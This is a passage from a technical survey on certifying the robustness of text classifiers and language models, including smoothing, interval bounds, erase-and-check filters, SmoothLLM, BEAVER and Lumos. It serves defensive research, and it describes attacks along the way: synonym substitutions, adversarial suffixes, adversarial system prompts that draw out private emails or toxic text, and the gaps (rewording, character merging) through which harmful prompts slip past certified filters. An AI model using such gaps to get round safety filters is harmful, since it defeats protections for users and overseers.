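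Accuracy under attack is a less reliable measure of robustness. TextFooler, a synonym attack, reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on AG-News to 15.8% and RanMASK's to 55.1%. When RanMASK averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, its accuracy under attack was 42.7%. TextFooler searches for small changes in the scores, which voting hides, so part of RanMASK's apparent robustness came from a weakness of the attack.

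### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) covers edits that change a text's length. Its method deletes each token independently with probability p and joins the remaining ones. If an attacker inserts a token, the noise deletes it with probability p, leaving a copy that the original could have produced. If the attacker deletes a token, the altered text produces the same copies as the original does when the noise deletes that token. Deletion noise therefore protects against insertions, deletions and replacements.

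Replacements are the worst case. After r edits, the vote shares shift by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9, the bound is 0.19 for two edits and 0.271 for three, as in the SAFER example.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the tokens are bytes. It reached 91% certified accuracy against any combination of up to 128 byte edits. This took about a thousand predictions per file, whereas checking every altered file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ predictions. With an ordinary majority vote, certifying against 128 edits requires the classifier to use no more than one byte in 185.

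Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the certificate to more than two classes and applied it to RoBERTa, counting edits in whole words:

| Dataset | Average length | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, ordinary → smoothed | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 words | 80% | 94.8 → 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 90% | 93.5 → 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 words | 90% | 98.0 → 97.8% | 6 |
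| Satirical news | 385 words | 95% | 94.2 → 92.1% | 8 |

A deletion rate of 90% can't certify more than six edits even with a unanimous vote, and the median spam email reached that limit. Increasing the rate to 99% raised the median to 25 edits, with 84% clean accuracy. On the much shorter AG-News articles, the same rate reduced clean accuracy to 25%, which is no better than guessing among four classes. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed deletion rate with an adaptable one.

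Other recent work applies these kinds of noise to new tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect search rankings, and *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and fills the gaps with similar words.

### A different noise for each kind of edit

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use a separate theorem for each type of attack. Each certificate limits a different quantity:

| Attack | Noise | What the certificate limits |
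|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | The sum of the substitutes' ranks, where the closest synonym has rank 1 |
| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of words | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffling, plus Gaussian noise on the embeddings | Total movement, and the ℓ2 size of the change in the embeddings |
| Deletion | Shuffling, plus random blanking of words | Total movement, and the number of words deleted |

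For example, a substitution radius of 200 lets an attacker replace every word in a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms.

The insertion and deletion certificates cover less than their names suggest. Inserting a word at the start of an n-word text moves nearly every other word by one place. The total movement, as the method measures it, is 2n − 2, but the theorem can't certify a total above n. Huang and colleagues (2024) conclude that these certificates don't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit in a text of more than two words. A tighter analysis might cover more, because a vote over complete shuffles of a text can't depend on word order.

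### Smoothing after an encoder

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, combine smoothing with IBP in a method called CISS. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector, and BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 transformer layers, classifies noisy copies of that vector. Certification takes three steps:

1. IBP computes a box containing every vector that the encoder could produce from the allowed substitutions.
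2. The box gives an upper bound on how far the vector can move in the ℓ2 norm.
3. Gaussian smoothing, with 30,000 noisy copies, gives the distance over which the vote can't change. If this is at least as large as the bound, the prediction holds.

If the vector has 100 coordinates and each can move by at most 0.2, the vector can move by at most √100 × 0.2 = 2. With a noise level of 1 and a vote share of 0.99, smoothing certifies a distance of 2.33, which is enough. If each coordinate could move by 0.25, the bound would be 2.5 and the certified distance would be too small.

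Training adjusts the encoder to keep the bound below the smoothing radius. The certificate covers any number of substitutions from the list, but not insertions, deletions or words outside the list.

### Results on shared datasets

The table compares certified accuracies from two papers. In both, the attacker could change every word. Ye and colleagues ran the tests in the fourth column, and Zhao and colleagues ran those in the last two. The table gives the number of forward passes each method used in its own paper.

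| Method and network | Guarantee | Forward passes | IMDB, synonyms with similarity of at least 0.8 | IMDB, Jia's list | Yelp, Jia's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, convolutional network | Deterministic | about 2 | 79.7% | 68.6% | 83.8% |
| IBP, BERT | Deterministic | about 2 | – | no usable result | no usable result |
| SAFER, convolutional network | Probabilistic | 5,000 | 81.2% | – | – |
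| SAFER, BERT | Probabilistic | 5,000 | 87.4% | 69.2% | 80.6% |
| CISS, IBP encoder with BERT | Probabilistic | about 30,000 | – | 76.5% | 90.6% |

Only figures in the same column were measured with the same substitution set. IBP's result on IMDB differs by 11 points between the two tests, which is more than smoothing's lead over it in either. Jia and colleagues' own result, with a list filtered by a language model, was 74.2%. SAFER with BERT drops by 18 points between the same two tests. The gap between the 87.4% in one paper and the 68.6% in the other therefore reflects the synonym lists more than the methods.

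The two results for convolutional networks in the fourth column are the fairest comparison, because they use the same list and type of network. SAFER leads by 1.4 points on 1,250 reviews, which could be chance. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.9% and IBP certified 14.0%, a difference too large to be chance. Switching SAFER to BERT added another six points on IMDB, which means much of smoothing's best result comes from the better model.

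SAFER doesn't always beat IBP, even with a better model. With Jia's list, SAFER with BERT barely beats IBP with a small network on IMDB, and loses by three points on Yelp. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues predicted occupations from biographies, SAFER with BERT certified 72.6% and IBP with a convolutional network certified 70.2%. CISS beats both methods on both datasets in Zhao's test, but half of its certificate comes from IBP, so its results are evidence for combining the approaches.

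The comparisons in *Text-CRS* are harder to interpret, because the main table gives certified accuracies without a radius. Zhang and colleagues say their method is more accurate than SAFER and CISS in every setting, but their table lists 84.0% for CISS and 78.8% for Text-CRS on IMDB with BERT at the highest noise level.

Smoothing is clearly ahead for edits that change the length of a text. CERT-ED certified at least half of its AG-News predictions against any two word edits. A one-character edit, even one that adds or removes a space, amounts to at most two word edits, so these certificates also cover every one-character edit. Even if that half included every misclassified article, CERT-ED's certified accuracy for one-character edits would be at least 43%. The reported figure for LipsLev, the Lipschitz method for edit distance, is 38.8%, and its clean accuracy was 18 points lower than CERT-ED's.

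### Why depth defeats interval bounds

Zhao and colleagues report no IBP result for BERT because the intervals became too wide to be useful. If the intervals grew tenfold at each layer, as in the earlier example of an untrained network, 12 layers would make them a trillion times wider. Attention loosens the bounds further.

Xu and colleagues showed that training can keep bounds tight in a small transformer, so attention alone doesn't rule out useful certificates. But BERT's value comes from its pretrained weights, and changing them enough to keep the intervals narrow through 12 layers would probably destroy much of what it learned. Zhao and colleagues tried only IBP on BERT, so their result doesn't show that every form of bound propagation would fail.

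Smoothing avoids the problem because its certificate depends only on the votes. SAFER also changes the words before the tokenizer splits them into pieces, so it doesn't matter if a synonym has more pieces than the original word. Each of IBP's boxes is tied to a fixed position, so IBP is hard to apply to models that take pieces of words as input.

### What smoothing's flexibility costs

As with images, smoothing needs a model that can handle the noise. Ye and colleagues trained BERT's top layer on reviews with randomly substituted words, and the masking and deletion methods also train on noisy text. Pretrained language models such as BERT are a good starting point for masking because they learned language by filling in masked words.

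Bound propagation takes much less computation than randomized smoothing. Certifying 1,000 reviews with Jia's IBP-trained network took five seconds. SAFER would need five million forward passes to certify the same reviews, each through a much larger model if it used BERT.

The chance of a false certificate matters less, as with images. RanMASK and CERT-ED allow a 5% chance of one per text, and SAFER allows 1%. But with 5,000 copies and two classes, lowering SAFER's rate to one in a million would raise the required lead by only about 0.03.

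For a classifier built on a pretrained language model, smoothing is the practical choice. But a service that must certify millions of short texts may do better with a small IBP-trained network, which needs about 1/2,500 as many passes and has only slightly lower certified accuracy in some of these tests.

### Do synonym lists preserve meaning?

IBP, SAFER and CISS all certify predictions against a fixed list of substitutes, usually words with similar embeddings. But Pruksachatkun and colleagues note that the list they used allows "women" as a substitute for "girl".

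Small errors also add up when an attacker can change every word. If each substitution had a 97% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others, 20 substitutions would preserve it 54% of the time. Many of the texts that these certificates cover may therefore be ungrammatical or mean something else.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether successful attacks had kept the original meaning. For TextFooler's synonym substitutions, it labeled the meaning as preserved in 58% of AG-News articles, 78% of Amazon reviews and 85% of IMDB reviews. This is weak evidence, because the judge was an old language model that may have missed small changes in long texts. The test also covered altered texts that a classifier got wrong, not a random sample from a synonym list.

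A model trained with too broad a list of substitute words learns to ignore real differences in meaning, which lowers its accuracy. If the list is too narrow, attackers can use words that aren't on it. Zeng and colleagues point out that TextFooler considers up to 50 substitutes per word, while another attack, BERT-Attack, generates new substitutes for each sentence.

Masking and deletion don't need a list, but their certificates also cover changes that should alter the prediction. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" takes one edit and can reverse the correct label of a short review. A classifier that resisted every such edit would misclassify one of the two versions. Huang et al. (2024) acknowledge this problem for sentiment analysis. Edit distance suits spam and fake-news detection better, because the evidence is usually spread over many words. It suits malware detection better still, because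 the number of edits roughly measures the attacker's effort and nobody has to decide whether two files mean the same thing.

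## What can be certified about large language models?

No method can yet prove that a large language model (LLM) responds acceptably to every version of a prompt that an attacker might write. Existing guarantees cover small language models, filters placed in front of larger models, or a large model's responses to prompts fixed in advance.

### Why this is harder than classification

A certificate for a classifier proves that its margin stays positive. An LLM writes its response one token at a time, and many responses to the same prompt may be acceptable. A verifier can treat each step as a classification, with one class for every token in the vocabulary, but it must then certify every step to certify the whole response. If it succeeded on 99% of tokens, independently, it would certify only 37% of 100-token responses. Most systems also sample tokens from the model's probabilities, so even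 an unaltered prompt has no single response to preserve.

There are also far too many possible prompts to check exhaustively. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) notes that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only queries the model must, in the worst case, try every input in the set being verified. Longer contexts make this worse because they give an attacker more places to make changes.

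Researchers also haven't agreed on a perturbation set for language models. Image researchers settled on norm balls, but someone trying to get a harmful answer from a language model can reword the request, surround it with other text or switch languages, and no standard distance covers all of these changes.

A single typo can change several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "certification" but splits the misspelling "certifcation" into "cert", "if" and "cation". The missing letter causes three token edits, one replacement and two insertions, so a certificate against two token edits doesn't cover it. A ball around the original embeddings doesn't cover it either, because the number of embeddings has changed. A certification method can avoid this problem by counting changes in characters or words and adding noise before the tokenizer runs, as SAFER and CERT-ED do.

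### Bounds on small language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for all of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The intended guarantee is that no change to the embeddings within a given radius alters the most likely next token. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible next tokens, too many to bound tightly, so the method uses a zonotope for a small number of them and a cruder Lipschitz bound for the rest. At a radius of 0.002, the largest tested, it certified 20 of 50 samples. In most cases, there is probably no other token's embedding within that radius.

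The calculation is deterministic, but its soundness depends on a safety multiplier in the Lipschitz bound. With a multiplier of 1.5, PGD changed the predicted token in two samples that the method had certified. A larger multiplier removed the known failures, but this does not prove that there are no others.

Work on larger models has started. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards enclosing shapes suited to large GPT models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes from the verifier CORA in experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

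*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that limiting the Lipschitz constant to avoid loose bounds would make large language models less capable. A small constant forces attention to spread its weights fairly evenly, but many tasks require the model to pick out one token and ignore the others.

### Contexts of any length

Most verifiers for text handle an input of fixed length, and their computation grows with it. Xie and Alanwar ask when interval bounds remain useful however much text a model reads. They study recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number h in the state follows the rule

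h ← a·h + u

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the layer keeps, and u is the new information. If the attacker can influence both, each has an interval. Write c and r for the centre and radius of the interval for h, and let a_r and u_r be the radii for a and u. The radius then changes by

r ← a_max·r + a_r·|c| + u_r

As long as a_max, the upper end of the interval for a, is below 1, each step shrinks the radius carried over from the previous step, and r converges to a finite value. For example, if a is in [0.89, 0.91] and u is in [0.49, 0.51], the upper bound on h is at most 5.67 after any number of tokens, which is also the true limit. The lower bound converges to 4.33, while the true limit is 4.45.

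Whether this works depends on how the layer updates its state:

| Type of layer | Interval bounds over a long context |
|---|---|
| Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real numbers | Stay finite, because each number is only scaled by a positive factor |
| S4D with complex numbers | Can grow without limit, because each step rotates the state |
| LSTM, GRU | Stay finite but can become too wide to be useful |

Replacing boxes with disks solves the problem for the rotating layers, because a rotated disk is still a disk. The disk's radius is then at most π/2 times that of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains every reachable state. LSTMs and GRUs have no similarly simple fix. Their outputs stay within a fixed range, so the bounds can't diverge, but in Xie and Alanwar's trained models the bounds reached their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. The team also constructed an LSTM whose interval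 eventually has a width of at least 0.94 for any perturbation radius above zero, even though the true range shrinks with that radius.

The resulting certificate is deterministic and guarantees that a document keeps its label when any number of copies of a given passage precede it, even if the attacker alters each copy differently within the allowed boxes. The certificate can also cover every context made from a given set of tokens, but in the experiments this second guarantee was informative mainly when the set contained one token. Neither guarantee covers arbitrary long conversations.

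Xie and Alanwar tested only small models. On one task, minGRU-type models trained on this certificate got over 80% clean accuracy in every run. Their certified accuracy was only a few points below their certified accuracy for the document alone. Mamba did worse, falling below 78% clean accuracy in two of three runs. Forgetting helps a model pass this kind of test. After 4,096 further tokens, the minGRU-type models retained no detectable trace of the document, which would be a serious defect in an assistant that needs to use a long context. The results also don't apply to attention, which most LLMs rely on.

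### Checking a prompt with parts erased

Instead of bounding the LLM's outputs, a developer can certify a filter that screens prompts before they reach it. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and co-authors published in 2023, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the filter flags a harmful prompt in its original form, the system is guaranteed to reject it even after an attacker adds up to d tokens, because one of the erased versions checked is the original prompt. The guarantee holds for any filter and is deterministic if the filter is. The certified detection rate is therefore the rate at which the filter catches unaltered harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and co-authors reported a rate above 90% against suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

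The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Limit on added tokens | Filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | 3 | 166,751 |
| Anywhere, separately | 20 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Only the first row is practical for a busy service. More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt can contain a harmful one. For example, erasing "not" from "how not to poison a dog" leaves a harmful prompt.

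The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, since erasing tokens from a reworded prompt doesn't recover the original. It can also fail when the attacker types characters instead of supplying tokens, because the added letters may merge with the last word of the prompt into a new token. Erasing tokens then can't recover the original prompt. The developer could fix this by erasing characters instead, but that would require more checks.

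### Smoothing a prompt

Smoothing requires a vote among a small number of classes, so it can't certify free text directly. It can certify a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether the model's response complies with it. It guarantees that the majority judgement over random variations of the prompt stays the same however the prompt is changed, up to a given number of edits, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

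Strict theorems of this kind are hard to use against long additions. With random deletion, certifying against a 20-token suffix requires deleting more than 96.6% of the tokens, even if the vote is unanimous. That leaves about three tokens of a 100-token prompt.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Alexander Robey and co-authors, needs much less noise because its guarantee assumes more, namely that an attack fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. The defence changes random characters in each copy of the prompt. Suppose 20 of a prompt's 100 characters belong to the attack and each copy has 10 random characters changed. If k is 2, the attack fails in 64% of copies, so a vote over 101 copies blocks it more than 99% of the time. If k is 3, it fails in only 32% of copies and the attacker nearly always wins the vote. The defender can't know k for an attack that nobody has seen.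 The guarantee is therefore conditional and covers one class of attacks, so it isn't a certificate in the sense used for images.

Researchers are still extending smoothing to newer architectures. *CertMoE* (2026), for example, adapts it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks.

### Verifying a classifier on top of an encoder

In the verification competition's safeNLP benchmark, a transformer encodes a whole sentence as one list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network then classifies the embedding, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether the system is a robot. The verifier proves that this network assigns the same class to every embedding in a box. The guarantee is deterministic, but it covers only the classifier and not the much larger transformer.

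A paraphrase with the same meaning might therefore fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside it. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. Developers can estimate it by generating paraphrases and counting how many fall inside the verified boxes, but this test does not prove that the complete system is robust.

### Bounding the probability of a bad response

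Methods can certify much larger models when the guarantee doesn't have to cover altered prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt satisfies a given rule. The rule can be any deterministic program that accepts or rejects a finished response.

BEAVER uses branch and bound, but it splits the possible responses instead of the inputs or neurons:

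1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved beginning of a response. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If the response is finished, check it against the rule.
4. Repeat until every unresolved piece has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose finished responses with a total probability of 0.60 satisfy the rule, others with 0.15 break it, and 0.25 is unresolved. The true probability of satisfying the rule must then lie between 0.60 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so the verifier can stop without examining the rest. BEAVER needs no relaxation because every step is an ordinary run of the model on actual text, so it works on a model with 70 billion parameters, while interval bounds fail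 on BERT.

The team tested five open-weight models for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. For each task, they combined ordinary test requests with adversarial system prompts to make 300 prompts. The table gives the toxicity results for four models, alongside results from a verifier with the same budget that samples responses at random and adds up their probabilities.

| Model | BEAVER: risky / safe / undecided | Sampling: risky / safe / undecided |
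|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 32 / 0 / 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |

Sampling wastes computation when it draws the same response twice. For insecure code, the difference was much smaller, with 155 risky prompts against 130 for Llama-3.3-70B. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes.

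Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to check whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. They sampled reasoning texts from two models and bounded the answers that could follow each one. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rule, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

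The responses in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of beginnings to explore grows quickly with length. The bounds also assume that the system samples directly from the model's probabilities (a temperature of 1). The reliability of a "safe" verdict depends on the rule used to judge responses, which for toxicity was another neural network's score. Changing even one character of the prompt requires a new verification.

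### Certifying an average over prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts, for example by linking related questions in a graph and drawing random paths through it. The program samples prompts, checks the responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, the same kind of statistical bound that randomized smoothing uses. With a stated confidence, such as 95%, the interval contains the share of acceptable responses over that distribution. This probabilistic guarantee requires no access to the model's weights.

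With Lumos, the team found that Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, gave unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time in simulated right turns in the rain. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification is the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems, because white-box verifiers are too imprecise for models this large and can't be used on proprietary ones. That is fair for people without access to the weights, but a developer who has them can use BEAVER to get deterministic bounds for individual prompts, as Lumos does.

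An average is also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. If all 300 sampled responses were acceptable, the failure rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million prompts, and an attacker needs only one. These certificates are therefore more useful for proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

When a company runs the model on its own servers, users also can't tell whether the certified weights produced the response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model generated a particular response. Such a proof doesn't show whether the response is safe, but it could let users confirm that a published certificate applies to the model that answered.
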